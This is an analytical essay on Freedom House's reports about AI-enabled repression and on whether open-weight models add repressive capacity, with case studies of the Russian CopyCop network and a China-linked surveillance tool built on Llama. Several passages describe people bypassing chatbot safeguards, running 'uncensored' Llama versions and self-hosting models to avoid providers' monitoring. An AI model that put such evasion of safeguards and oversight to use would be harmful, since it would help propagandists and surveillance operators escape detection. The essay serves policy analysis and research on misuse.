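# Freedom House and human rights researchers on AI-enabled repression and open-weight models

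## What Freedom on the Net 2023 found about AI and repression

Freedom House is a Washington-based nonprofit, founded in 1941, that promotes democracy and grades countries on how free they are. It publishes two annual surveys: *Freedom in the World*, on political rights and civil liberties generally, and *Freedom on the Net*, on rights online. The thirteenth edition of *Freedom on the Net*, titled "The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence", came out on 4 October 2023. Its main finding, Time (2023) reported, was that internet freedom had fallen for the thirteenth year in a row, partly because of AI.

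In the lead essay of *Freedom on the Net 2023*, Freedom House researchers Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023) argued that AI can make censorship, surveillance and disinformation "easier, faster, cheaper, and more effective". Their claim concerns AI in general, and their evidence bears only indirectly on whether it helps repressive states that anyone can download some AI models for free.

### Open weights and added capacity

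The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, publishes this file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. Many writers loosely call such models "open-source", although the developer may keep the training data and code private. With a hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the provider keeps the file. Users can reach the model only through the provider's service, so the provider can monitor what they do and close their accounts.

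Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on one's own or rented machines, where its developer can't see how it is used. Safeguards are the training and filters that developers add to make a model refuse harmful requests, such as one for a thousand fake comments praising a minister.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, listed what changes once a model's weights are released. More people can access the model, customise it more deeply (including by training its safeguards away), and run it without sending data to a third party. The developer cannot take it back and by default cannot see how anyone uses it, though some monitoring remains possible when users go through a specialised hosting firm. Users can also bypass the safeguards on hosted models. Funk and colleagues cited researchers who had done so with popular chatbots and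 obtained text that mirrored Russian propaganda about Ukraine.

Each of these properties could be useful to a security ministry, but that shows little about the risk of open models, because the ministry may have other ways of getting the same result. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. A similar measure for governments is added capacity, the repressive capacity a state gains from open weights beyond what hosted models, its own models, older software or human labour would give it. Repressive capacity is the ability to censor, watch, punish or mislead people in order to keep power. A ministry that replaces 200 paid commentators with a downloaded model gains no added capacity if the posts, their effect and the cost stay the same.

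The framework has six steps. The analyst

1. names the threat, the actor behind it and that actor's resources;
2. describes how much of the harm already happens without open models;
3. describes the defences already in place;
4. looks for evidence that open models make matters worse against that background;
5. asks how easily defenders could adapt;
6. states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The seven kinds included disinformation but not state censorship or surveillance. The disinformation study had shown that language models cut the cost of writing propaganda, but not that there would be demand for more of it, that it would influence readers, or that open models would get it past existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues added that distribution,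 which involves maintaining fake accounts and evading platform moderators, probably costs more than the writing.

They reached a different conclusion about faked sexual images, where they found the marginal risk considerable because users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person and defences are weak. This matters for repression because such images are often used to attack women who criticise the powerful. But one example in the Freedom House essay, the smear campaign against the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, relied on older software. It took place in 2018, four years before the release of Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely available open image generators.

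Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for the Llama 2 series would cost around $6 million at February 2024 rental rates, which gives a rough price for a government building its own model instead. That sum would matter little to a large government but more to a poor one, which would also have more trouble finding the engineers. If open weights add capacity anywhere, it is probably in states with little technology industry of their own.

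### How Freedom House built the survey

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023* covered events from June 2022 to May 2023 in 70 countries, home to 88 percent of the world's internet users. More than 85 analysts and advisers scored each country on 21 indicators, for a total between 0 (least free) and 100 (most free). Obstacles to access account for up to 25 points, limits on content for 35 and violations of users' rights for 40. An outside researcher or organisation usually drafts each country's report, researchers debate the draft scores at a regional meeting, and Freedom House staff make the final review. Iceland scored highest in 2023, with 94 points. China scored lowest, with 9, followed by Myanmar with 10 and Iran with 11.

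Freedom House staff compiled the figures on AI separately from the country scores. They identified several ways AI had worsened repression and gathered information on them across the 70 countries, using the country reports and outside sources such as the AI Incident Database and the research firm Graphika. The scoring questions cover AI in only a few places, such as AI surveillance without proper oversight, so the index does not measure how much of a country's decline is due to AI.

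Funk and colleagues did not cite AI in explaining the largest declines in internet freedom, which makes the headline of Freedom House's press release weaker than it sounds. The press release, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), stated that innovations in AI had contributed to the thirteenth year of decline. The largest drops were in Iran (5 points), the Philippines (4), and Belarus, Costa Rica and Nicaragua (3 each). Funk and colleagues attributed them to network shutdowns and blocked apps, a law requiring people to register SIM cards under their real names, long prison terms, harassment of journalists, and forced exile.

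The survey's funders included Google, Amazon, Verizon, the Internet Society, several foundations, the Dutch foreign ministry and the US State Department's human rights bureau. Some of these donors have a stake in how governments regulate AI. Freedom House states that donors do not influence its research priorities, findings or recommendations. The essay still criticised Google and Twitch, which Amazon owns, for layoffs that cut into teams working on elections, AI ethics or content moderation, and the accompanying recommendations called on Congress to reform or repeal US surveillance laws.

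### What the four main counts measure

Freedom on the Net 2023 found that governments in 47 countries used commentators to manipulate online discussion deceitfully or covertly, twice as many countries as a decade earlier. These commentators are officials, hired contractors or party loyalists, and people rather than AI still do most of the work. Myanmar's military ordered thousands of soldiers to spread its messages and harass critics. In Kyrgyzstan, political parties hired bloggers and high-school students, although one group also reportedly paid $350,000 for an AI-generated bot network that created 150 fake profiles a day.

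Governments in a record 41 countries blocked websites with political, social or religious content. Blocking websites is the oldest form of internet censorship and needs no AI. The 41 and the 47 both come from a table of nine "key internet controls", which lists a country under a control if it occurred there at least once during the year. A government that blocked one news site counts the same as the government of Belarus, which has blocked more than 9,000 websites.

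Freedom on the Net 2023 counts 22 countries (21 in its online summary) with laws that either require social media companies to use automated systems to remove banned speech or push them towards automation by setting deadlines that human moderators could hardly meet. The press release mentioned only laws that "mandate" automation, which overstates the finding. The existence of a law is also little guide to how much speech companies remove. Nigeria, for example, introduced a 48-hour deadline in October 2022, but Funk and colleagues could not establish how far the authorities had enforced it since the presidential election of February 2023.

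Freedom on the Net 2023 found that AI tools that generate text, images or audio were used in 16 countries to distort information on political or social issues. The count covers use by anyone, not only governments. In May 2023, Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, was in open conflict with the military-backed establishment. He shared an AI-generated video of a woman fearlessly facing riot police to suggest that the country's women stood with him. In the United States, accounts affiliated with the campaigns of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis, rivals for the Republican presidential nomination, shared videos with AI-generated content to damage each other. One video mixed three genuine photographs with three fabricated pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the health official whom many Republican voters disliked. In France, a manipulated image of police beating an elderly man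 circulated during mass protests, often with comments disparaging President Macron.

The 16 is therefore not a count of repressive states, and it is too high as a count of governments that used generative AI against their own citizens in 2022 and 2023. Funk and colleagues also called it a likely undercount, because researchers and fact-checkers have difficulty telling whether content is AI-generated, many AI companies do not require labels, and fakes are often hard to trace to their makers. The essay does not give enough information to correct for either problem.

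### Three routes from AI to repression

The country cases are more informative than the totals because they show where the technology came from. In early 2023, Venezuelan state media distributed videos in which AI-generated anchors delivered pro-government messages on a nonexistent English-language news channel. The videos were made with an online subscription tool from Synthesia, a company that generates synthetic presenters from footage of paid actors. Freedom House at first described Synthesia as the creator of a fake broadcast. On 21 November 2023, it corrected this to say that clients had made the broadcast with Synthesia's tool, which the company called a violation of its terms of service. Graphika linked the same tool to "Wolf News", another fictitious station, whose videos promoted Chinese Communist Party messages to American audiences but were of poor quality and reached few people.

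Synthesia hosts its tool, so a state outlet could get AI propaganda from an ordinary commercial service, against the provider's rules, without needing a downloadable model. A hosting provider can also find the customer and close the account, which the developer of a self-hosted model cannot do. How much that matters depends on how quickly the provider notices, and in this case the videos had already gone out.

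India's government instead made private companies use AI to censor for it. In early 2023 it ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict access within India to a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat during Narendra Modi's time as the state's chief minister. The country's information technology rules also require large platforms to use automated tools to look for content that officials have already ordered removed, so the two companies had to find and take down other posts sharing the film, including ones no official had seen. Students in Kolkata still held their own screening. Funk and colleagues added that this kind of automation hides the state's role, which makes censorship less politically damaging to the government.

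The capacity here comes from legal power over companies that already own moderation software. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reported that India has since tightened its deadlines, with new rules from February 2026 giving platforms 3 hours to remove whatever the authorities flag, down from 36. With less time for review, platforms rely more on automated moderation and remove more content by default. Open-weight models might save a small platform some money in meeting such a deadline, but the law would compel it to remove the content with or without them.

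China's government restricted access to ChatGPT and regulated domestic chatbots. In February 2023, regulators ordered Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their services, including third-party apps that gave access to it. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store to comply with local rules. Developers of domestic products such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen must ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, as the Communist Party defines these, and the chatbots must adhere to "core socialist values". The internet regulator approved 41 suppliers in June 2023, and five chatbots opened to the public that August. Chinese chatbots have refused to discuss Tiananmen Square and have repeated the party's claims about Taiwan.

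All of these controls act on a company, whether it runs the chatbot, the app store or the messaging service, so they work well against hosted models. When someone runs a copy of a model on a private computer, the regulator has no such company to instruct, although any censorship the developer trained into the weights remains in the copy.

Funk and colleagues identified no open-weight model in any of their country cases, and they mention open-source models in only one sentence, which warns about the future. Their thesis is that AI improves surveillance, censorship and disinformation, and they describe surveillance systems that search social media for dissent or match faces to find protesters. But the essay has no chapter on surveillance and doesn't count the countries that use AI for it.

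### What the essay conceded

Funk and colleagues acknowledged that much repression still did not involve AI. Authorities restricted internet connections in at least 16 countries during the year (not the same 16 as in the count of AI fakes). Iran had one of the more technically advanced censorship systems, but the sudden surge of dissent after Jina Mahsa Amini died in custody in September 2022 overwhelmed it, and the authorities resorted to cutting the connection. Filters are trained on past material, which does not include the new slogans and images that a sudden uprising produces. In Turkey's 2023 election, a widely shared video spliced together from ordinary clips falsely showed an outlawed Kurdish militant group backing the opposition candidate. President Erdoğan promoted it as substantially true while appearing to acknowledge that someone might have doctored it.

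Later events support this. Vesteinsson recorded a nationwide shutdown in Iran in 2026 that lasted about 88 days, the longest in the survey's history, when AI tools were far better and cheaper than in 2023. His edition covered only 38 countries, after Freedom House paused work on 34 others, so nobody can repeat the 2023 counts for a comparable set of countries.

Freedom on the Net 2023 also concedes that chatbots may give people behind a national firewall indirect access to censored information, if they can reach one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from the global internet, including material that authoritarian governments suppress at home. Allie Funk and her two co-authors compared this with the early promise of news websites and social media, and expected governments to close this gap too. Vietnamese officials had already warned citizens not to use ChatGPT, saying it smeared the Communist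 Party. In the press release, Funk went further and said that AI can help people evade censorship and document abuses if designed and deployed safely and fairly.

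## What Freedom House has said about open models, 2023 to 2026

### A forecast about disinformation

The 2023 essay discusses open-source models in only one sentence, at the end of a passage on disinformation. Funk and colleagues first describe the safeguards that OpenAI and Google add to their chatbots and how researchers get past them. They then predict that the dangers of AI-assisted disinformation campaigns "will skyrocket" as malicious actors develop more ways to "bypass safeguards and exploit open-source models", and as other companies release rival products with fewer protections.

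Funk and colleagues cited no case of anyone using an open model for disinformation and gave no date or measure for judging the forecast. They made no such prediction about censorship or surveillance.

This forecast lists open models as one of three ways around safeguards, along with tricking a hosted chatbot and switching to a less restrictive commercial product. If disinformation became more dangerous, any of the three could be the cause. A propagandist who already has such a product gains little from downloading an open model, except that no provider can cut off access. The forecast would be relevant to whether open models give propagandists added capacity only if that advantage mattered in practice.

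The essay's glossary lists Meta's LLaMA next to GPT-4 and Claude as examples of large language models. It has no entry for open-source or open-weight models and doesn't distinguish them from hosted ones. Funk and colleagues complained that most AI models are opaque and controlled by a handful of companies. Supporters of open models often make the same complaint and propose publishing the weights to fix it, but Funk and colleagues wanted regulators, civil society groups and an informed public to supervise the companies.

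### Which tools the 2023 cases involved

For most of its examples of AI-generated disinformation, the 2023 report doesn't identify the tool at all.

| Case in the 2023 report | Tool | Type of access |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news channels with pro-government Venezuelan and pro-Beijing messages | Synthesia's video generator | Hosted |
| Researchers' tests that produced text mirroring Russian propaganda | Popular chatbots | Hosted |
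| Refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square | Chinese companies' chatbots | State-licensed |
| Removal of banned posts in India and Vietnam | Social media platforms' moderation systems | Run by the platforms |
| Campaigns by Team Jorge, an Israeli disinformation firm | The firm's own platform, which writes text from keywords | Underlying model unidentified |
| Network of fake profiles in Kyrgyzstan | Unidentified | Unidentified |
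| Videos from Imran Khan and from accounts tied to the Trump and DeSantis campaigns | Unidentified | Unidentified |
| Fake video of President Biden making transphobic comments | Unidentified | Unidentified |
| Fake Brazilian news report of a poll lead for President Bolsonaro | Unidentified | Unidentified |
| Audio clip of a Nigerian candidate apparently planning to rig the vote | Unidentified | Unidentified |
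| Image of French police beating an elderly man | Unidentified | Unidentified |
| Sexual deepfakes of Nina Jankowicz, a US disinformation expert | Unidentified | Unidentified |

Some of the unidentified tools may have been open models. A picture or audio clip usually carries no reliable record of the software that made it, but the provider of a hosted tool can search its customer records and publish what it finds. Cases involving hosted tools are therefore more likely to become public, and Freedom House's examples would include more of them even if propagandists used hosted and open tools equally.

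The scoring questions don't fill this gap. Freedom House's question on website blocking covers whether the state acquires "advanced technology to automate censorship or increase its scope", or makes internet providers do so. Its question on manipulation covers whether officials or others secretly use automated systems to amplify favoured narratives or smear campaigns. Neither covers what kind of model the system runs on, so a ministry that filtered posts with a downloaded model would score the same as one that bought an equivalent filter from a contractor. That is reasonable for an index of people's freedom, since the person whose post disappears is no better off either way, but it means the scores can't show whether open weights made a difference.

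### The 2023 recommendations and a self-hosted model

Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2023) do not propose restricting the release of models. On AI, they call for independent audits, human rights impact assessments, labels on AI-generated media and cryptographic signatures that record where content came from. Most of these measures would do little to constrain a security ministry that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers.

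Companies are supposed to publish impact assessments before they launch an AI service or bring it to a new market. The developer of an open-weight model can do this once, before release. After that, people can copy the model across borders without the developer deciding to enter a market, and a government ministry can retrain the model until the assessment no longer describes it. A law could also require audits of whoever deploys a model, but that helps only where courts and regulators can enforce the law against their own government.

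Labels and signatures depend on whoever runs the model to add them. To sign an image, the provider's software computes a short fingerprint of the file, signs the fingerprint with a secret key and attaches the result. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the image came from that provider and that nobody has altered it since. A ministry with its own copy of the model can leave out the signing step. The missing signature would prove little, because most genuine photographs don't have one either. Signatures are more useful when a news organisation signs its real footage.

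Freedom House also wanted companies that export surveillance and censorship technology to report each year on their human rights checks and list the countries they had sold to. A developer that releases a model as a free download has no buyers to list. The recommendation would still apply to a contractor that built a censorship system around that model and sold it abroad, because the contractor would be exporting censorship technology.

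Open models weaken rules about conduct less, since those rules apply whatever tool is used. Freedom House wanted governments to keep surveillance legal, necessary and proportionate, and it asked the EU to prohibit facial recognition and "predictive policing". It also wanted democracies to impose sanctions on people who take part in reprisals against online speech. A repressive government can ignore such limits and bans at home, but foreign sanctions can still reach its officials. Funding for independent media and for software that detects AI-generated content would also help, whichever model produced the content.

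Much of this weakness would exist without open weights. An EU or US audit law doesn't bind a Chinese ministry that uses a Chinese company's chatbot. Open weights matter here mainly when a government would otherwise have rented a foreign service such as Synthesia's, because the provider could have labelled the videos and cut off the government's access.

The term "open-source" appears in the 2023 recommendations, but not about AI models. One passage uses it for intelligence work with public material, such as monitoring social media, which Freedom House wanted to limit. Another asks democracies to support "open-source and user-friendly technologies" that help people evade censorship and surveillance. Governments can also download and study those tools, and Freedom House evidently doesn't consider that a sufficient reason to keep software closed. It has not said whether the same reasoning applies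 to model weights.

### The forecast a year later

Freedom House's 16 October press release, *Election Meddling and a Growing Assault on Free Expression Online* (2024), announced the next edition and a fourteenth year of decline. The edition's essay, *The Struggle for Trust Online* (Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker, 2024), did not mention open models. It returned to the broader prediction about AI and disinformation, and found that generative AI did not yet seem to have "dramatically enhanced" the impact of influence operations, which are covert, coordinated efforts to shape public opinion under false identities. The available evidence suggested a minimal effect on election results.

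Part of that evidence came from the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed body that works with fact-checkers. It found that generative AI played a part in only about 4 percent of the false and misleading narratives it detected in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament elections. Because OpenAI hosts the model behind ChatGPT, it could detect groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel using the chatbot in otherwise conventional campaigns. It had announced in May that it had stopped these groups, and none of their campaigns reached many people.

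One year of evidence is limited, and Funk and colleagues acknowledged a major research gap in detecting these campaigns and their use of AI. Still, the 2024 findings count against the idea that easy, unrestricted text generation is enough to make propaganda much more dangerous. They fit the argument by Kapoor and colleagues that distributing propaganda is harder than producing it.

Opposition parties ran into the same problem. Before Pakistan's February 2024 election, Imran Khan's party used an AI avatar of him to deliver speeches he had written in prison, at online rallies held to get around a military crackdown. Users had difficulty reaching the internet and social media during the rallies, and the avatar was of no use to those who couldn't connect. The essay does not name the tool used to make the avatar, either.

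In its *Policy Recommendations* (2024), Freedom House added that watermarks, the hidden marks that companies can put in AI-generated content, are useful but no "silver-bullet solution". It asked companies to consider the privacy of human rights defenders before recording where content comes from. It also urged governments to restrict exports of "surveillance technologies of concern", including commercial spyware. Freedom House therefore favours keeping some tools away from repressive states, but its advice on surveillance did not extend this to model weights. The case for restricting spyware exports applies only partly to model weights, because spyware exists to break into people's devices, while a language model has many harmless uses, and an export ban cannot recall a file that is already public.

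Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) was more definite about the costs of influence operations, reporting that AI had lowered them by automating the work. Its clearest example again involved a hosted model. According to OpenAI, a network of bots used messages written by ChatGPT to promote the ruling party before Ghana's December 2024 election. CopyCop, a Russian network that switched to downloaded models, is a later case that fits the 2023 forecast better.

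### AI sovereignty and Thailand's Pathumma

The 2025 edition also covered a subject closer to open weights, AI sovereignty, which is the aim of keeping AI models, data and computing under a national government's control. Freedom House warned that this could add to repression in authoritarian countries, where models built under official oversight may censor criticism of the government, investment in AI may make surveillance more effective, and home-grown AI may make it easier to isolate a country's internet. It also listed benefits, including better protection of sensitive data, economic gains outside the richest countries and models that suit local languages.

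Freedom House pointed out that many of these "sovereign" projects depend on US or Chinese companies for cloud computing, chips and other support. It did not discuss published weights as another form of foreign support, though they could save a government a lot of money by letting its engineers adapt a downloaded model to the local language and rules instead of training one from scratch. In 2023, Funk and colleagues suggested that the dominance of English-language tools might slow the spread of generative AI in disinformation. If so, open weights would help remove that obstacle for both governments and their citizens.

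Freedom House saw a clear risk that projects like Pathumma LLM would treat state censorship as part of local culture. Thailand's National Science and Technology Development Agency introduced Pathumma in early 2025 as a model that would "understand Thai context and culture". Criticism of the monarchy is a serious crime in Thailand, and in March 2024 a court sentenced one activist to 25 years in prison for 18 social media posts.

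That is a reasonable worry, but Freedom House reported no test of how Pathumma answers questions about the king. It also did not say whether the agency trained the model from scratch or adapted an open-weight one. The case is relevant to open weights only if the agency adapted one, and even then it would show that open weights can help a state build its own model, not that the state uses the model for repression.

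Iran's plans suggest a more specific use for open models, which is to keep AI services running during an internet shutdown. In March 2025 an Iranian vice president announced a national AI platform, and a senior scientist on the project said it would work even if the country were completely cut off from the global internet. A model hosted abroad would be unreachable then, so the platform needs one that runs on machines inside Iran. Downloading open weights is one way to get such a model, but Freedom House does not say whether Iran did so. This could matter in shutdowns like the 88-day one Iran imposed in 2026. Shutdowns also hurt officials and businesses, and a government that can keep AI services running for them may find it easier to keep everyone else offline. Citizens who had saved a model on their own computers could also keep using it, although it would have no current news.

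Freedom House mentioned open-source models by name once in this discussion, when it described India's plan, announced in January 2025, for research into open-source language models that can handle the country's many languages. It treated the plan as an ordinary development project that needs human rights safeguards, a much milder tone than in its 2023 forecast. The two remarks are consistent because the forecast was about propagandists, while the India remark was about public research.

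Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) do not mention open models. They ask governments that build or deploy AI to assess the risks to human rights, let affected communities comment, plan how to reduce the risks and then evaluate the results. They also ask companies that help governments build AI for public services to make their own human rights checks. But when a ministry downloads a model, the developer is not a partner in the project and may never hear of it. The recommendations ask firms that provide computing and cloud services to make such checks too. This is harder to avoid, because a ministry that runs a downloaded model on rented machines depends on a provider that could refuse the business, though a ministry can escape this check by owning its machines.

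### The 2026 edition

The essay in Freedom House's latest survey does not mention open models. In a single sentence, Vesteinsson noted continuing concern that AI models can reinforce the censorship practices of regimes like those in Russia and China. He did not name a model, cite a test, or distinguish chatbots that a government controls at home from models that people in other countries download.

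Vesteinsson's discussion of AI dealt mostly with new laws on narrower problems, such as impersonation and sexual images made without consent. One of these laws, in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, made it a crime to use AI to imitate someone without permission or to spread disinformation intentionally, with an exception for journalism. In May 2026 the authorities used it to detain two online journalists, apparently because they had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. Officials could similarly use a law against downloadable models to punish their critics, for instance by prosecuting an activist for having such a model on a laptop. That would be a reason for a human rights group to hesitate before calling for such a law, though Vesteinsson did not make this argument.

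## Two state-linked operations that used downloadable models

Freedom House predicted in 2023 that propagandists would exploit open models, but it had no case to cite. Investigators have since reported evidence of state-linked groups doing so. A Russian propaganda network that researchers call CopyCop very likely writes its articles with a downloaded model. In a case OpenAI named "Peer Review", people probably based in China worked on code for a surveillance tool built around Meta's Llama.

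CopyCop targets readers in the United States, France and other countries, mainly to weaken support for Ukraine. This is foreign propaganda and does little to help the Kremlin control Russians. The people behind Peer Review described monitoring protests abroad about human rights in China, which is repression in the strict sense. CopyCop is still useful evidence because researchers followed it before and after it got its own model, and because a government could use the same tools against its own citizens.

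### CopyCop with a hosted model

CopyCop's websites pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. Recorded Future, a US threat intelligence company, tracks the network through its research division, Insikt Group. It believes the main operator is John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow.

Recorded Future, in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), counted twelve websites and more than 19,000 articles in the CopyCop network by March 2024. The operators had a language model rewrite stories from real news outlets with a political slant, then published them automatically, about once an hour on each site. They carelessly published more than 90 articles on one site that still contained the instruction to take "a conservative stance" against the French government's policies. Based on such traces, Recorded Future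 judged that the network was "very likely" using OpenAI's models. If so, CopyCop could mass-produce slanted news with a hosted model despite its safeguards.

Hardly anyone shared these articles. The stories that spread were made by hand, often with a faked video or document as evidence. One claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought King Charles's former home, and a single post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day.

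Recorded Future published its findings on 9 May 2024, and within three days the operators had registered 120 new sites. In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), it reported finding 1,041 invented journalists on the new sites. By early June, the AI-written content had received "little to no amplification" on social media, except for content on one French-language site.

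### The move to a private server

The explanation for the switch comes mostly from an October 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted. It draws on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service obtained. In spring 2024, Dougan's sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems, and he pressed for money to build a server that could generate its own content. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid him, and some of the payments came after the trouble started. The new server was running by the summer.

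Dougan told the Post that nobody sends him money and that the documents must be fabricated. He also denied being behind DC Weekly and similar sites. Earlier that year, however, he had said publicly that he owned several sites researchers had tied to DC Weekly.

In December 2024 the US government imposed sanctions on the Moscow institute that it said had directed the work. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, GRU money helped pay for the AI server, at least 100 websites and the rent on the apartment where the server was kept. The Treasury said the institute built the server to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would block its activity. Propagandists faced blocking by hosting companies long before language models existed, and a private server avoids it whatever software it runs. Neither the Post nor the Treasury named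 the model.

### How Recorded Future identified Llama

In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (September 2025), Recorded Future reported that the CopyCop network had created more than 300 websites that year and was likely using two "uncensored" versions of Meta's small Llama-3-8b model, which other people had altered to refuse fewer requests. Its analysts were much more confident in some claims than in others.

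| Claim about CopyCop | Recorded Future's confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It rewrites news articles with a language model | "Almost certainly" | Chatbot replies left in published articles |
| It runs uncensored models on its own servers | "Very likely" | Dougan's statements, a login page and a script shown on television |
| It uses two altered versions of Llama-3-8b | "Likely" in the key findings, but "potentially" one of the two in the detailed analysis | Dougan's mention of Llama, a stated training date and the popularity of the two versions |

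Recorded Future follows a US intelligence standard in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, but "potentially" has no defined probability.

The evidence for self-hosting is fairly strong because several independent clues point to it. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news. He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to train models on. In March, a web address tied to him showed the login page of a program for chatting with self-hosted models. In June, he told French media that he did not rely on commercial AI services, and the footage showed a script calling Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine.

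The case for the two specific versions is much weaker. A stray chatbot reply in one February 2025 article gave January 2023 as the model's training cutoff. Recorded Future matched this to a Llama model with a March 2023 cutoff, noting that models can be wrong about their own dates. It then picked the two most popular uncensored versions on public download sites. This is a reasonable guess, but less popular versions remain possible, and the analysts also switch between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The exact version hardly matters for added capacity, meaning what open weights give a state beyond its other tools. It is more relevant that either version would run on a good desktop computer.

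### What self-hosting changed

Recorded Future judged that CopyCop's methods had seen "only marginal improvements", and it grouped the self-hosted models with a trick for mirroring one fake website on another's address. This judgement deserves some weight because the company has a commercial reason to make CopyCop sound formidable. It sells tools for monitoring such networks and recommends them in the same report. Its analysts did call the network's impact "significant" compared with other Russian operations, but they attributed this to fabricated stories and the influencers who spread them.

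The growth in websites is poor evidence that self-hosting helped. The largest relative increase, from 12 sites to more than 130, came in May 2024, before the new server was running. Many of the sites also have little purpose except to look like news outlets. Of 35 aimed at Americans in 2025, only six had carried CopyCop's own fabrications or received any mention on social media.

McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told the Post that the network's views had grown from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million by October. The 64 million is a running total since September 2023. If the May figure is too, the network gained a little under 5 million views a month before May and a little over 5 million a month afterwards, as a US presidential election approached. One faked video about the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz, which Dougan's network probably made, got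 nearly 5 million views on X in a day. If NewsGuard counted it, that video could account for most of the increase in the monthly rate.

CopyCop reached politicians without using its own server. One of its early stories falsely claimed that Zelensky had bought two yachts with US aid, and several senior Republicans cited it as a reason to stop funding Ukraine.

AI probably helped the network publish more. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a Russia-linked propaganda site, found that the site produced more disinformation on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones. But the study compares the site with and without AI, and a hosted model could have produced the same gain, so it does not show that self-hosting makes propaganda more persuasive.

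Self-hosting may have made the articles worse. Recorded Future thinks that uncensored local models follow instructions less reliably, and it found articles that included the model's requests for clarification. But CopyCop made similar mistakes in 2024 with what were very likely OpenAI's models, so the errors may be due more to the operators than to the software.

Running its own copy of a model plausibly helps CopyCop keep operating, because no AI provider can close its account or read its prompts. Clint Watts, who heads Microsoft's threat analysis centre, told the Post that Dougan understood this and knew that producing content in-house made detection and restrictions less likely. The benefit is practical, because the network had already had trouble with Western AI services.

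That probably added only a little capacity. The operators might instead have opened new accounts under false names or used a Russian company's hosted model, though Dougan would have had to accept its restrictions. They also still depended on other companies. In 2025, most of CopyCop's American-themed sites used the protection service Cloudflare and were almost certainly hosted on a server belonging to Akamai, another US firm. Either company could stop serving the sites, and social media platforms could remove the accounts that promoted their stories.

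### Peer Review and the surveillance of protesters

OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked in China. They wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland office hours. One of their main activities was writing what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and searched them for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations.

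The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify the claims, and the operators had a reason to exaggerate because they were writing sales pitches.

OpenAI's evidence about Llama comes from one account in the group. Its user debugged code that appeared designed to run the tool. The code "most frequently named" the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, running through Ollama, as the model for the tool's analysis and writing. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its own models, and did not know whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. So the case shows that someone was trying to build a surveillance tool around Llama, but not that the tool ever identified a protester.

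A working language model would be useful for this job because keyword searches miss a rally announced in slang or in an image, and human translators can read only so many posts a day. But a hosted model can do the same work. The Peer Review operators used ChatGPT to read and translate screenshots, some of which announced Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

A self-hosted model could do this in bulk without revealing to an American company whom the operators were watching. A contractor in China could get much the same privacy from a Chinese company's hosted model, since that company could not refuse the security services. Llama might have made the tool cheaper or easier to build, but it probably gave the Chinese state little it didn't already have.

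OpenAI has a stake in how people read this case. It sells access to hosted models, and in its report it promotes the "unique vantage point" that AI companies get from observing malicious users. A surveillance tool built on a competitor's free model helps OpenAI make that argument, although it has also released open-weight models since August 2025. OpenAI words its claims about Llama carefully and also disclosed misuse of ChatGPT, which reflects badly on the company. The larger problem is that OpenAI did not publish the code, so outsiders cannot check what the code did.

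### The detection gap

OpenAI learned of the tool only because the people behind it used ChatGPT to debug its code. If they had debugged it themselves or with a downloaded model, neither OpenAI nor Meta would have seen anything. OpenAI wrote that judging the operation's impact would require information from others, including "operators of any open-source models", but when a security contractor hosts the model, the contractor is the operator.

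CopyCop was easier to find because propaganda has to be public. Researchers could read its articles, trace its web addresses and watch its suspected operator on television. Surveillance leaves much less public evidence, so a police agency that ran a downloaded model on its own machines could go unnoticed until someone leaked documents or left a server exposed.

The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they overrepresent careless operators. Neither the short list of cases nor the gap in detection shows whether states use open models for surveillance rarely or often.

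### China's "cyber special operations"

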